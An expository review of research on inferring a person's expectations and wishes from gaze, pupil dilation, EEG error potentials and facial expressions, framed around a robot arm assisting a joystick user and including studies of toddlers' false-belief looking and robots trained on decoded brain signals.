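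Two-year-olds may still understand false beliefs despite these results. Kampis and colleagues point out that many children failed to look ahead even in practice trials, when the woman knew where the ball was. They also cite an experiment in which adults failed to look at the right place when the object stayed in the scene, although adults can surely work out what a mistaken person will do. Like the ball players who kept their eyes in the middle, these adults apparently made predictions that their gaze did not reveal.

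### A bear, a mouse and 1,224 people

Researchers from both sides of the dispute then designed a new experiment together, in a project called ManyBabies 2. They began with a simpler question than false belief because children could pass some false-belief tasks just by keeping track of who knows what, as Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) had noted. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reprints the study in full.

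Participants watched an animated bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, came out of one of its two exits and hid in the box beside it. In four practice trials, the bear saw where the mouse hid and followed it. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched the mouse move or stood outside with its back turned throughout. The bear then entered the tunnel, and researchers recorded where participants looked for the next four seconds. The table gives the results implied by the study's fitted models.

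| Looks at the exit nearest the mouse | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' first looks | 62% | 40% |
| Adults' looking time | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers' first looks | 57% | 69% |
| Toddlers' looking time | 56% | 66% |

Adults took account of what the bear had seen. When it had seen nothing, they looked more at the wrong exit, as if they expected an ignorant bear to make a mistake rather than choose at random. One adult's first look is still weak evidence, because a first look at the mouse's exit is only about 1.5 times as likely when the bear knows where the mouse is as when it does not. A report from the hypothetical camera that could barely detect surprise has the same likelihood ratio.

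Toddlers looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know where the mouse was, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. For looking time, the data were about 21 times as probable if the two conditions differed as if they did not. For first looks, they were only 2.4 times as probable.

Schuwerk and colleagues suggest several explanations. Toddlers may have lost track of the story. While the mouse changed boxes in front of the bear, adults' eyes moved between the two animals about 2.9 times and toddlers' only about 1.2 times, so many toddlers may not have noticed that the bear was watching. They may also have been bored by a fifth trial in which the bear saw the mouse hide. Or they may have understood the bear's problem and expected the mouse to help by showing itself. In that case, toddlers were predicting what the mouse would do and adults what the bear would do, so the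 same look would reflect different expectations in the two groups. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal this difference.

### Exclusions and missing looks

Southgate and colleagues left out 16 of their 36 children, and Kampis and colleagues left out 111 of 160. ManyBabies 2 left out a smaller share, though still 36% of toddlers and 13% of adults. Equipment also affects how many participants are lost. Zimmer describes a related study that lost 42% of toddlers when it recorded them at home through webcams, compared with 10% in laboratories.

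Some of these children had been inattentive, but many had looked at the wrong window in the last practice trial. The original study excluded such children to make sure that the rest were predicting what the woman would do. But a child who guesses will pass this check half the time. In the study by Kampis and colleagues, 49 of the 90 otherwise usable children passed. If children who predicted always looked at the correct window and everyone else guessed, about 8 of the 90 were predicting and 82 were guessing. About 41 of the guessers would have passed by luck, making up most of the group that the researchers analysed. In the study by Kulke and colleagues, a similar check would have excluded 220 of the 460 children, and those who passed it did no better in the test than those who failed. A robot that used one practice movement to decide whose gaze to rely on could also accept people who had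 guessed correctly.

Even a recorded look may not be a prediction. In the study by Kulke and colleagues, 29 children looked at neither window within two seconds, and 113 were already looking at one when the signal came. The ManyBabies 2 researchers therefore counted a first look only if it began after the bear had entered the tunnel. But their measure of looking time included only looks at the two exits, so a toddler who glanced at the correct exit for a fifth of a second and looked away from both exits for the rest of the time would get a perfect score. Researchers running robot studies also have to decide how to treat trials in which the user never looks at a goal.

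### What a group result implies about one child

To be useful for judging individuals, a measure should give similar results when the same person takes the test again. Kaltefleiter gave the same children a false-belief looking test at two, three and four years of age, but a change in a child's score could reflect development as well as an unreliable measure. Other evidence is discouraging. Kulke and colleagues found no correlation between two anticipatory looking tasks that were supposed to measure the same ability. In ManyBabies 2, toddlers' scores in the practice trials correlated with their test scores at 0.15 when the bear knew where the mouse was, and at 0.11 when it did not. A correlation of 0.15 means one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

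Longer looking at impossible events may be more stable. In 2021 Jasmin Perez and Lisa Feigenson reported that infants who looked longer at one such event at 11 months also tended to look longer at a different one at 17 months. If some infants consistently react more strongly than others, an observer has to compare each look with what is usual for that infant, as is also true of adults' timing errors.

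Even successful experiments leave a lot of uncertainty about individuals. *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* reports that 34 typically developing children looked more, on average, at the correct window in a false-belief test. Their average score was 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference (p = 0.024). But the standard deviation was 0.55, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the children looked more at the wrong window.

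A high success rate also does not show that every child can do the task. The original study's 17 correct looks out of 20 would be typical if each child had an 85% chance of looking at the correct window. The same result would be just as typical if 14 children understood the woman's mistake and always looked correctly, while the other six understood nothing and half of them guessed right. Because each child had only one test trial, the researchers could not tell which of the 17, if any, had guessed.

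## Pupil and brain responses to unexpected outcomes

A person's pupils tend to dilate about a second after an unexpected outcome, and scalp electrodes can record a brain response within about a quarter of a second. Neither response requires the person to do anything or look at a particular place. If both responses depended only on how improbable the person thought the outcome was, researchers could use them to distinguish the mistaken joystick user from the resigned one, who wanted cup B but expected cup A.

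### What makes pupils dilate

Preuschoff, ’t Hart and Einhäuser (2011), in *Pupil Dilation Signals Surprise*, used a card game in which wins and losses could each be expected or unexpected. Twelve people played 90 rounds each. They bet on whether the second of two cards, numbered from one to ten, would be higher or lower than the first, and a recorded voice then announced the cards five seconds apart. Someone who had bet on a lower second card had eight chances in nine of winning after hearing "nine", but one in nine after hearing "two". A loss after the nine was therefore as surprising as a win after the two.

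Players' pupils dilated more after surprising second cards. The difference was clearest 1.12 seconds after the card, when dilation correlated at 0.76 with the researchers' measure of surprise. This seems to be a correlation between averages for the 18 possible combinations of odds and result, so the relationship in single rounds was probably much weaker. Wins and losses never produced reliably different pupil responses.

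Each bet was worth only 20 euro cents, and people may react differently when they care more about the result. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of affected beliefs*, participants received feedback about themselves. Their pupils dilated more the further the feedback was from what they expected (β = 0.067, p = 0.032), but also more when it was worse than expected (β = −0.113, p = 0.017).

In the card game, players knew the odds from the first card. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) reports an experiment in which 30 people had to learn what to expect. They predicted the next number in a series. The numbers varied around an average that occasionally jumped without warning, so a number far from the prediction could be chance variation or the first sign of a jump. Participants' pupils dilated more when a jump was more probable, which depended on the size of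 their error relative to the usual variation in the series.

The one exception was that pupils also dilated when people predicted a number exactly, perhaps because such a success was rare and pleasing. A robot that treated every dilation as a sign of a mistake would misread a user who was delighted that the hand had reached the right cup.

Another experiment with the virtual racquetball game described earlier tested whether pupils respond to the player's own expectations. The researchers used how high each of 44 players looked just before the bounce to estimate which bounce that player expected, and then calculated the player's error. Players' pupils dilated more after larger errors (t(31) = 2.74, p = 0.01) and when the player's expectations then changed faster (t(31) = 3.43, p = 0.002). They did not dilate reliably more after bounces that would have surprised an ideal learner who had seen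 the same balls (p = 0.09).

This is encouraging for an observer who wants to combine a person's gaze before an outcome with their reaction after it. But the average effect of the error was only about half the standard deviation between players. If their results followed a bell curve, nearly a third of players showed no effect or the opposite one. Swinging a racquet can also dilate the pupils, which adds noise.

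The direction of the response can change too. *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error* (Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2026) compared two learning tasks. In one, 24 people used a cue to predict which way a striped pattern would tilt. In the other, 47 people judged whether a letter and a colour had usually appeared together, and a tone indicated whether they were right. The researchers calculated how much each outcome should have changed an ideal learner's beliefs, which is the Bayesian surprise described earlier. In the tilt task, pupils were smaller during the first second when the outcome should have changed beliefs more, but the direction of this relationship depended on the task.

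The timing of the measurement also matters. In the letter task, pupils were 5.0% above their starting size about one second after feedback that an answer was wrong, and 2.2% above it after feedback that an answer was right. Less than two seconds later, they were 1.1% below their starting size after wrong answers and 0.1% above it after right ones, so a robot that measured too late could mistake one response for the other.

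### Light, effort and arousal

Changes in light affect the pupil far more than surprise does. *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition* reports that a listening task dilated the pupil by 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, about 10 to 20 times less than the changes that light produced. A user's glance from a dark worktop to a white plate could therefore hide any pupil response to the movement of the robot's hand. Preuschoff and colleagues avoided this problem by announcing the cards aloud, and Nassar's experiment used numbers and a background of nearly equal brightness.

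To subtract the effect of light using a camera, a robot would need data on how a given user's pupils respond to light and on how their response to surprise varies with light level. In the listening experiment, the pupil response to the task itself differed between dark and bright surroundings, even though the task was equally hard.

Effort and doubt can dilate the pupils before anything surprising happens. Urai, Braun and Donner (2017), in *Pupil-linked arousal is driven by decision uncertainty and alters serial choice bias*, found that after people made a choice, but before they learned whether it was right, their pupils dilated more when they were less certain. A joystick user struggling to remember the mode might show the same response before the hand moves. Measuring the change in pupil size from just before the outcome helps, but the pupil reacts slowly, so its response to the decision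 can overlap with its response to the outcome.

General arousal is harder to separate from surprise because it may also affect learning. In a second experiment that Nassar reports, the sound that marked the start of each viewing period occasionally changed. Participants' pupils dilated when it did, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the sound. If their pupils had been relatively small beforehand, participants also changed their next prediction more than usual. Similarly, if a door slams as the robot's hand reaches a cup, the user's pupils may dilate and the user may revise their idea of how the controls work, although the robot moved exactly as they expected.

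The absence of a response is also weak evidence, because people may not notice an outcome. In *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, unexpected pictures produced larger pupils 1.5 to 2.8 seconds after they appeared when people were paying attention to the pictures. There was no significant response when people were attending to something else, but the difference between the two conditions was not reliable.

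### Two brain responses to feedback

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp that arise when many neurons are active together. The response to a single event is usually hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so researchers average recordings from many similar events.

The P300 is a positive wave that begins about 300 milliseconds after an event and tends to be larger when the event is rare or unexpected. But it doesn't measure only surprise. *Relationship between reward-related evoked potentials and real-world motivation in older people* reports that in older people living with HIV, the wave was larger after gains than after losses (F(1,74) = 7.18, p = 0.009). Stewardson and Sambrook (2020), in *Evidence for parietal reward prediction errors using great grand average meta-analysis*, also report reward prediction errors in recordings from near the back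 of the head, where the P300 is usually strong.

In *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome*, people made difficult decisions and then learned whether they had been right. Their pupil responses and a slow brain wave (called the P3 in an earlier version of the work) both reflected the difference between their confidence and the result. The two responses were unrelated. If that is also true of robot users, recording both would provide more evidence than recording either one twice.

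The feedback-related response comes slightly earlier, about 250 milliseconds after feedback, when the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp is lower after bad news than after good news. Researchers call this difference the feedback-related negativity, or the reward positivity if they think of it as a rise after good news. According to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, the dip interrupts a rising wave that is probably the P300. The overlap makes the two hard to measure separately, because a large P300 can make the dip look smaller.

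### Better than expected, or just unexpected?

In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the feedback-related response reflects the reward prediction error. According to their theory, the voltage should rise when an outcome is better than expected and fall when it is worse. *Feedback Related Negativity*, a thesis on the dispute, notes that most of the evidence for the theory came from experiments with money or feedback on performance.

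Deborah Talmi and colleagues tested the theory with physical punishment in 2013. An unexpected shock to the finger also produced a reward positivity. They concluded that the response reflects how much an outcome stands out, whether it is good or bad. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found something similar with wins and losses. The voltage was lower when people missed a win than when they won, but also lower when they escaped a loss than when they lost. Because escaping a loss is good, Huang and Yu suggest that the response reflects whether people got more or less of something than they expected, not whether the result was better or worse.

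Other experiments support the original theory. In 2016 Heydari and Holroyd had people move through a virtual maze where they could receive money in one condition and a small shock in the other. The voltage was higher both when people received money and when they avoided a shock, as the theory predicts. *Mediofrontal event-related potentials in response to positive, negative and unsigned prediction errors* describes an experiment designed to separate an outcome's value from how much it stands out. In that experiment, the response to better-than-expected outcomes depended on value between 275 and 310 milliseconds after feedback.

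*A Neural Reward Prediction Error Revealed by a Meta-Analysis of ERPs* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2015) combined averaged recordings from many experiments. At the time of the feedback-related response, the voltage depended on the size and likelihood of rewards as a reward prediction error should. But size and likelihood also had strong effects across much of the recording, regardless of whether the outcome was good or bad. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since the recordings may combine a response to value with a broader response to anything important or unexpected.

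Hoy and colleagues offer another explanation. They analysed single trials of a task in which people judged a time interval, and found one response after losses and a different one after wins, each growing with the size of the prediction error. When the two overlap in an average, they look like a single response that rises for good news and falls for bad. If this is right, an observer could still tell good news from bad by identifying which response occurred. A later wave over the front of the head varied with the probability of the outcome, which would be more useful to an observer interested in beliefs.

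### How a signed response mixes belief with desire

For the joystick user, a response that followed the reward prediction error would create the same difficulty as the push. The mistaken user from the earlier example, who was 90% sure of getting cup B, had an error of −1.8 when the hand reached cup A. A user who is only 60% sure of getting the preferred cup, but values it by 3 more than the other, would have the same error if the hand reached the other cup (−0.6 × 3 = −1.8). Even a perfect recording of the reward prediction error could not distinguish the confident user from the hesitant one who cared more.

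A response that depended only on surprise would distinguish the two users, because the outcome has 3.3 bits of surprise for the first and 1.3 for the second. With both measurements, an observer could also estimate how much more each user valued the cup they missed. In practice, the observer would need to know how strongly each person's responses depend on surprise and on value.

Experiments confirm that the feedback-related response can depend on both whether feedback is negative and whether it is unexpected. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the dip was larger after "wrong" than after "correct" (partial η² = 0.578) and larger when feedback was unexpected (partial η² = 0.270). Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Like the strong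 frown described earlier, a large dip is therefore ambiguous, because it could reflect negative feedback, unexpected feedback, or both.

People may also change what they expect between the action and the outcome. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* links the feedback-related response to the difference between the feedback people received and what they expected after they had acted. Someone who pushes the stick and immediately realises that the arm is in the wrong mode will expect the hand to go to cup A before it arrives there. They may therefore show little response to the result, even though they were mistaken when they pushed.

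### Training robots with error potentials

An error potential is a brain response that follows an error a person makes or observes. Error potentials include the response to bad feedback and a similar dip in voltage after a person's own mistake. People also produce error potentials when they watch a robot do something wrong, so these responses interest robotics researchers.

To use error potentials, researchers record people's EEG while a robot acts correctly on some trials and makes mistakes on others. A program called a decoder learns to distinguish the two kinds of recording and then estimates, for each new recording, the probability that the person has seen an error. In many earlier systems, the robot changed what it was doing when the decoder detected an error. In 2021 Iason Batzianoulis and colleagues used error potentials to help an assistive arm learn how its user wanted it to move.

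Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error as part of the robot's reward. This part was 1 minus the probability, so the robot received 0.8 for a movement with an estimated 20% chance of being an error. The robot also received rewards for completing the task and penalties for hitting things.

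A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere on a cluttered table. For comparison, the researchers trained some robots without the brain signals and others with an additional, hand-designed reward for following a good path. The results table gives averages for the last third of training. An efficiency of 1 would mean that the robot's path was as short as the ideal one, and lower deviations mean that it stayed closer to that path.

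| Reward during training | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| With decoded brain responses | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| With hand-designed path reward | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Using the decoded responses raised the success rate from zero to an average of 39%, though the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Giving the brain signals more weight improved the results further.

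During the simulation, the researchers replayed brain signals from an older dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot. Nobody watched the simulated arm while it learned. The recordings could help only if the program played error recordings when the simulated arm did something wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot can learn from a noisy decoder, but not whether people would react to the simulated arm's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) is a master's thesis on the same experiment, so it provides no independent confirmation.

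### What a reaction to an error leaves out

Even a perfect decoder would detect only that something was wrong. If the user reacts when the robot's hand reaches one of two cups, the robot can guess that they wanted the other, but with eight objects, seven possibilities would remain. In 2020, Joseph DelPreto and colleagues dealt with this by building a system that used brain activity to detect that the robot had made an error and muscle activity to recognise the gesture with which the person corrected it.

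Like a correction, the reaction doesn't show why the outcome was wrong. A user who understood the controls perfectly may have seen the arm slip or changed their mind.

Kim and colleagues trained their decoder on people's reactions to robot actions that violated their expectations, but the robot uses the decoder's output as a measure of what people want. This works as long as people expect the robot to do what they want. If the arm finds an unfamiliar route that keeps it further from the glasses, the user may be surprised, and the robot could learn to avoid a route the user would have preferred. A user who has got used to the arm passing too close to the glasses may show no reaction, and the robot will keep doing it.

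Where the user looked earlier can supply some of the missing information. If a user looks at the shelf, pushes the stick and shows an error potential when the hand starts to slide across the table, the look suggests what they expected and the error potential suggests that it did not happen. But this rules out a resigned user, who expected the error and was still disappointed by it, only if the error potential follows surprise more than disappointment. The dispute over the feedback-related response leaves that uncertain.

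### Single reactions and new users

Averaging can make a weak response look much more useful than it is. Suppose an error lowers the voltage by 5 microvolts, while other brain activity varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Averaging 100 trials reduces that standard deviation to 1 microvolt, which makes the response clear. On a single trial, an observer using this voltage alone would correctly tell errors from non-errors only about 60% of the time. Decoders do better by combining measurements from many electrodes and time points.

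Pupil responses have the same problem. Nassar's experiment used two pupil measurements to estimate how much people would change their next prediction. Across single trials, the estimates correlated with the actual changes at only 0.067, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. A model that also allowed for differences between people raised the correlation to 0.38, partly because some people changed their predictions more than others throughout. In some people, larger pupil responses went with smaller changes, so a robot using a rule based on the average person would have got the direction wrong for them.

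Kim and colleagues trained their decoder on 11 of the 12 people and tested it on the remaining one, which is a realistic test for a robot with a new user. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but for some people it was barely better than chance. Many earlier systems avoided this problem by calibrating the decoder to each person, which takes time and requires examples of errors from that person. Without such examples, though, the robot cannot determine whether the decoder works well for a new user.

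When mistakes are rare, a decoder with 80% accuracy can also raise more false alarms than correct ones. If one push in twenty is a mistake, 1,000 pushes include 50 mistakes. A decoder that classifies both mistaken and correct pushes with 80% accuracy detects 40 of those mistakes but also raises 190 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms follow a real mistake. A robot in training can tolerate this because it collects many reactions, whereas a robot that has to decide whether one particular push was a mistake gets only one. With 25 independent reactions to the same kind of movement, even if the decoder had only 70% accuracy, the majority of its classifications would be correct about 98% of the time.

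It also needs the time at which the reaction should begin. In the recordings that Kim and colleagues used, each two-second segment started at a known event. There is no such event when a robot's hand drifts slowly towards the wrong cup, and two users may notice the error at quite different times.

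## Experiments that separate expecting an outcome from wanting it

A user who looks at cup B may expect to reach it or may only want it. Most of the experiments on eye and hand movements avoided this ambiguity by giving everyone the same goal. Other experiments varied how likely an outcome was and how good it was, so researchers could measure the effect of each.

### Crossing likelihood with value

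In the simplest version, the experimenter makes an outcome either likely or unlikely and either a gain or a loss, which gives four conditions. Suppose the outcome always appears at a marked place on a screen, and people look there beforehand on the following percentages of trials. The numbers are invented.

| | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 30% | 45% |
| Likely | 60% | 75% |

Making the outcome likely adds 30 percentage points, whether it is a gain or a loss. Making it a gain adds 15, whether it is likely or not. A researcher who compared only unlikely losses with likely gains would find a 45-point difference and, if studying expectation, would probably attribute all of it to expectation.

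The mistake gets worse when an observer combines several looks. Someone who knew only those two conditions would think a look 2.5 times as probable when the person expects the outcome (75/30). If the outcome is a gain, the correct ratio is 75/45, or about 1.7. Starting from even odds, this observer would reach odds of about 98 to 1 after five independent looks, when the correct odds are about 13 to 1. The 1.7 ratio also applies when distinguishing the mistaken joystick user from the resigned one, since both want cup B and only the mistaken user expects to get it.

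Recordings of everyday behaviour make it hard to separate expecting an outcome from wanting it, because people rarely choose to do things they expect to end badly. Recordings of people using a robot arm will therefore include many likely gains and few likely losses. To study likely losses, an experimenter has to take the choice away, for example by having the arm move by itself towards a cup that will cost the person money.

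### Cues that promise a gain or a loss

In *Seeing through rose-colored glasses*, Kress, Bristle and Aue (2018) varied likelihood and value with small sums of money. Each trial began with a written cue that stated a 90% chance of a gain, a 90% chance of a loss, or even odds. Eight pictures then appeared in a circle, and participants pressed a key to show which side of the screen the odd one out was on. That picture determined whether they won or lost 25 Swiss cents. The outcome with a stated 90% chance actually occurred on only 67% of trials.

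In the first experiment, 31 students looked for a happy face, which meant a gain, or a sad one, which meant a loss. The cue did not reliably affect how soon their eyes first reached the face. But once they found a happy face, they looked at it for more of the next half-second if they had expected a gain than if they had expected a loss (p = 0.009).

Happy faces might attract people for reasons unrelated to money, so a second experiment with 32 other students used coloured letters. The letter that meant a gain for half of the students meant a loss for the others. This time, students looked sooner at gains after a gain cue and at losses after a loss cue (p < 0.001 for both). When the odds were even, they looked at gains sooner than losses (p = 0.019), which suggests that value affected gaze independently of expectation.

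Kress and colleagues also concluded from the second experiment that optimistic cues affect attention more than pessimistic ones. They measured the effect of a gain cue as the extra time people took to find a loss after it, and the effect of a loss cue as the extra time they took to find a gain. The first difference was larger. But rearranging the terms gives the result a simpler meaning. If L and G are the times people take to find a loss and a gain, and the small letter shows which cue came first, then:

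(L_g − G_g) − (G_l − L_l) = (L_g + L_l) − (G_g + G_l)

The right-hand side is the extra time people took over losses, combined across both cues, so the greater strength of optimistic cues is the same quantity as a general advantage for gains. Across both experiments, this advantage tended to be larger in people who rated their own future as better than other people's, although the correlations were only about 0.25 to 0.27.

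Singh, Schüpbach and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of optimistic expectancies on attention bias*, repeated the letter experiment with 50 people in a brain scanner. On average, participants responded 375 milliseconds faster to expected targets than to unexpected ones (1,341 versus 1,716 milliseconds). After a gain cue, they took 483 milliseconds longer to respond to losses than to gains, and after a loss cue, they took 267 milliseconds longer to respond to gains. Averaged across the two cues, they responded 108 milliseconds faster to gains than to losses.

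These figures closely resemble those in the invented example. Likelihood made a difference of 375 milliseconds, and value made a difference of 108 milliseconds. If the experiment had used only gain cues, the comparison would have been between unlikely losses and likely gains, and the difference would have been 483 milliseconds, the sum of the two effects.

The scans showed more activity for unexpected targets in several regions, including the anterior insula, which tends to respond to things that stand out. In one part of the right insula, the response was about 4.7 units higher for unexpected targets than for expected ones, but only 0.2 units higher for losses than for gains. The researchers had selected this region because it responded to unexpected targets, which probably exaggerates the first figure. Even so, the response seems to have depended much more on likelihood than on value. Such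 a signal could help a robot infer what its user expects, but measuring it requires a brain scanner, which is impractical during everyday tasks such as cooking.

In both studies, people knew from the cue what to look for and found it faster, but they couldn't predict where it would appear because all eight positions were equally likely. Neither study measured what people thought would follow from an action. Similarly, a user with a blue mug in mind will spot it sooner on a crowded shelf, but that speed doesn't show what they think a push on the stick will do.

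*Active Confirmation Bias in the Evaluative Processing of Food Images* describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring a prediction. Participants saw a cue for a pleasant or an unpleasant image, followed by a blank screen for one or nine seconds. In the first experiment, the left side was paired with unpleasant images and the right side with pleasant ones. While the screen was blank, participants' gaze seemed to shift towards the predicted image's side. The shift was larger after cues that were always right than after cues that were right half the time. Presumably few people hope to see unpleasant food, so expectation explains a shift to the left better than desire does. The shift may also mean that participants were getting ready to respond on that side.

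### Rewards for particular eye movements

Anticipatory pursuit also seems to depend more on likelihood than on value. In *Reinforcement effects in anticipatory smooth eye movements* (2018), people's eyes began to drift before the target appeared, in the direction it usually moved. In one experiment, people earned money when their drift matched a set speed, and this had a small but reliable effect on the drift. In another, people won money more often when the target moved in one direction than in the other, whatever their eyes did, and this had no systematic effect.

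If hoping for an outcome made the eyes drift towards it, they should have drifted in the direction that paid more often. By contrast, Carneiro Morita and colleagues found that the drift rises steadily with the probability of a fast target. A drift to the right is therefore fairly good evidence that a person expects movement to the right, but weak evidence that they want it. The payments for particular eye movements point to a risk, though. A user who discovers that the robot goes wherever they look may start looking at things on purpose, and their gaze will no longer be natural.

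Rewards can have more effect on how the eyes follow a target once it is moving. In *Sensorimotor-linked reward modulates smooth pursuit eye movements in monkeys*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three monkeys follow a small square that moved at 20 degrees per second. They first measured each monkey's average eye speed between 120 and 270 milliseconds after the square began to move. In later blocks, the monkey received a drink only if its eyes moved faster than that average during the same period, only if they moved slower, or at random on half the trials.

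Rewarding fast eye movements made the eyes move faster, but mostly in the 150 milliseconds after the period that determined the reward. During that period, only one monkey's eyes sped up, and only when the square moved left. The effect took about 30 trials to become reliable. Rewarding slow movements had no consistent effect, and neither did giving rewards at random.

The monkeys had no cue about whether a drink was coming. Hu and colleagues cite other experiments in which people and monkeys did have such a cue, and a larger promised reward made their eyes move faster from the start. In *Encoding of reward and decoding movement from the frontal eye field*, researchers controlled the eye speed of two monkeys by changing either the size of the reward or the speed of the target. This implies that an observer who sees only that the eyes have sped up cannot tell whether the reward or the target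 speed changed.

### Looking at valuable and unpleasant things

Rewards have a stronger effect on saccades. *Rewards modulate saccade latency but not exogenous spatial attention* summarises earlier experiments, mostly with monkeys, in which saccades to rewarded places started sooner, moved faster and landed more accurately. When two targets appeared, the monkeys tended to look at the more valuable one.

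Something that once brought a reward can keep attracting attention after it stops mattering, which psychologists call value-driven attentional capture. A related bias can develop for directions. In *Reward learning biases the direction of saccades*, Liao and Anderson (2020) had people look at one of four disks and based their rewards on the direction of the eye movement. This training biased the direction of their saccades. A joystick user might similarly glance at the shelf because the good biscuits used to be there.

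Many reward experiments cannot separate a reward's value from its likelihood because they vary expected value, the size of a reward multiplied by its probability. *The Limitations of Reward Effects on Saccade Latencies* reports that distractors attract people's eyes more often when they appear in places with a high expected value. But a place that pays 10 cents every time has the same expected value as one that pays 20 cents half the time. If people look equally often at both, a look does not show whether they think the reward is certain or are hoping for a larger one.

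Value can affect whether someone looks ahead to a place where they know something will happen. In *Lateral habenula and periaqueductal gray neurons signal reward prediction error*, monkeys saw a scene of high or low value before a small point appeared. They looked at the point's position in advance at different rates in the two kinds of scene. After the point appeared, they took nearly twice as long to look at it in low-value scenes as in high-value ones. If people behave similarly, a user who does not look ahead may know what will happen but not care.

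Unpleasant things can repel or attract the eyes. In *Motivated gaze*, a review of eye-tracking research, Isaacowitz (2006) reports that optimists look less at unpleasant images than pessimists do, and that older people look away from negative faces and towards happy ones. Isaacowitz attributes this to people directing their gaze to keep themselves in a good mood. By contrast, *Ecological Origins of Object Salience*, a study of monkeys, includes unpleasantness among the things that make an object attract the eyes, along with reward, uncertainty and novelty. Someone who sees the robot arm heading for a wine glass might stare at the glass because they dread the crash, and a robot that treated the stare as a sign of what they wanted would keep moving towards the glass.

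An experiment that compares only gains with losses can miss this effect. Suppose people look at the place of a neutral outcome on 45% of trials, and at the place of a one-euro gain or loss on 60% (these numbers are also invented). Gains and losses attract equally many looks, so the researcher might conclude that value makes no difference, even though having a euro at stake adds 15 percentage points in both cases. Including a neutral outcome would reveal the effect.

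### Inferring belief and desire from a change of expression

The story about Grace and the plane crash is a crossed design for facial expressions, because it varies both whether she wants John to live and whether she thinks he was on the plane that crashed. In symbols, the model that Wu and colleagues used to infer her belief b and desire d is:

P(b, d | a, o, r₀, r₁) ∝ P(r₁ | b, d, a, o) × P(r₀ | b, d, a) × P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

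Here a is Grace's action, o is the outcome, r₀ is her expression before she learns the outcome, and r₁ is her expression afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that the four products must be scaled to add up to 1. When Grace only hears about the outcome and does nothing to cause it, the terms for her action drop out.

Suppose that Grace looks happy beforehand, then learns that John has died and looks sad. For illustration, assume that she looks happy beforehand with probability 0.8 if she expects the outcome she wants and 0.2 if she expects the other. Assume also that she looks sad at his death with probability 0.9 if she wanted him to live and 0.1 if she wanted him to die. If all four combinations are equally plausible at first, the formula gives these probabilities:

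| Grace wants John to | Grace thinks he was on | After seeing only the sad face | After seeing both faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | The safe plane | 45% | 72% |
| Live | The plane that crashed | 45% | 18% |
| Die | The safe plane | 5% | 2% |
| Die | The plane that crashed | 5% | 8% |

An observer who sees only Grace's sad face can be 90% sure that she wanted John to live, but can't tell what she believed. Her earlier happiness makes it likely that she thought he was safe. The observer can infer this even if she never looks surprised.

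To test the formula, Wu and colleagues asked groups of about 50 people to rate its separate parts, such as how plausible a particular face would be if Grace had a particular belief and desire. They multiplied the ratings and compared the results with what other people inferred when they saw the faces. They also tried three simpler explanations, none of which fitted as well overall:

- A version that ignored Grace's expressions did badly. Its correlations with people's judgements ranged from 0.09 to 0.53.
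- A version that ignored her action had correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 in the two experiments in which she caused the outcome. The full model had 0.99 and 0.95, but only the first of these differences was reliable.
- A statistical model that linked features of the events directly to mental states, without representing how beliefs and desires cause expressions, typically had a correlation of 0.58 on cases it had not been fitted to. The full model had 0.96.

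The full model's close fit shows that people combine expressions and actions roughly according to the formula, but it doesn't show that their assumptions about faces are right.

The experiments also help explain why participants made so little use of surprise. They could recognise it in Grace's face when they saw her without the story. Wu and colleagues suggest that, in the story, participants may have taken it as a sign that she was especially happy or sad. When some of the faces showed only surprise, participants thought Grace was more likely to be surprised by John's survival if she had believed he was dead. But they thought she was equally likely to be surprised by his death whether or not she had expected it, perhaps because a death is always shocking. Surprise at a mild or pleasant outcome is probably better evidence of a false belief than surprise at a death.

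Knowing that Grace had caused the outcome could help or mislead people who were inferring her belief and desire. In the story about the white powder, they could infer both from a single facial expression if her action made sense. For example, if she wanted John to live and put what she thought was sugar in his coffee, they could infer both from her happy face afterwards. But when she had thought the powder was poison and looked happy and surprised that he survived, people wrongly concluded that she had thought it was sugar. Assuming that people act sensibly can therefore make up for missing evidence, but Wu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when someone acts under coercion or out of addiction.

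An unchanged expression is also informative, though children find it harder to interpret. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character looked equally happy or unhappy before and after the outcome, the children could tell what she had wanted but not consistently what she had believed. Adults in the same study could infer both.

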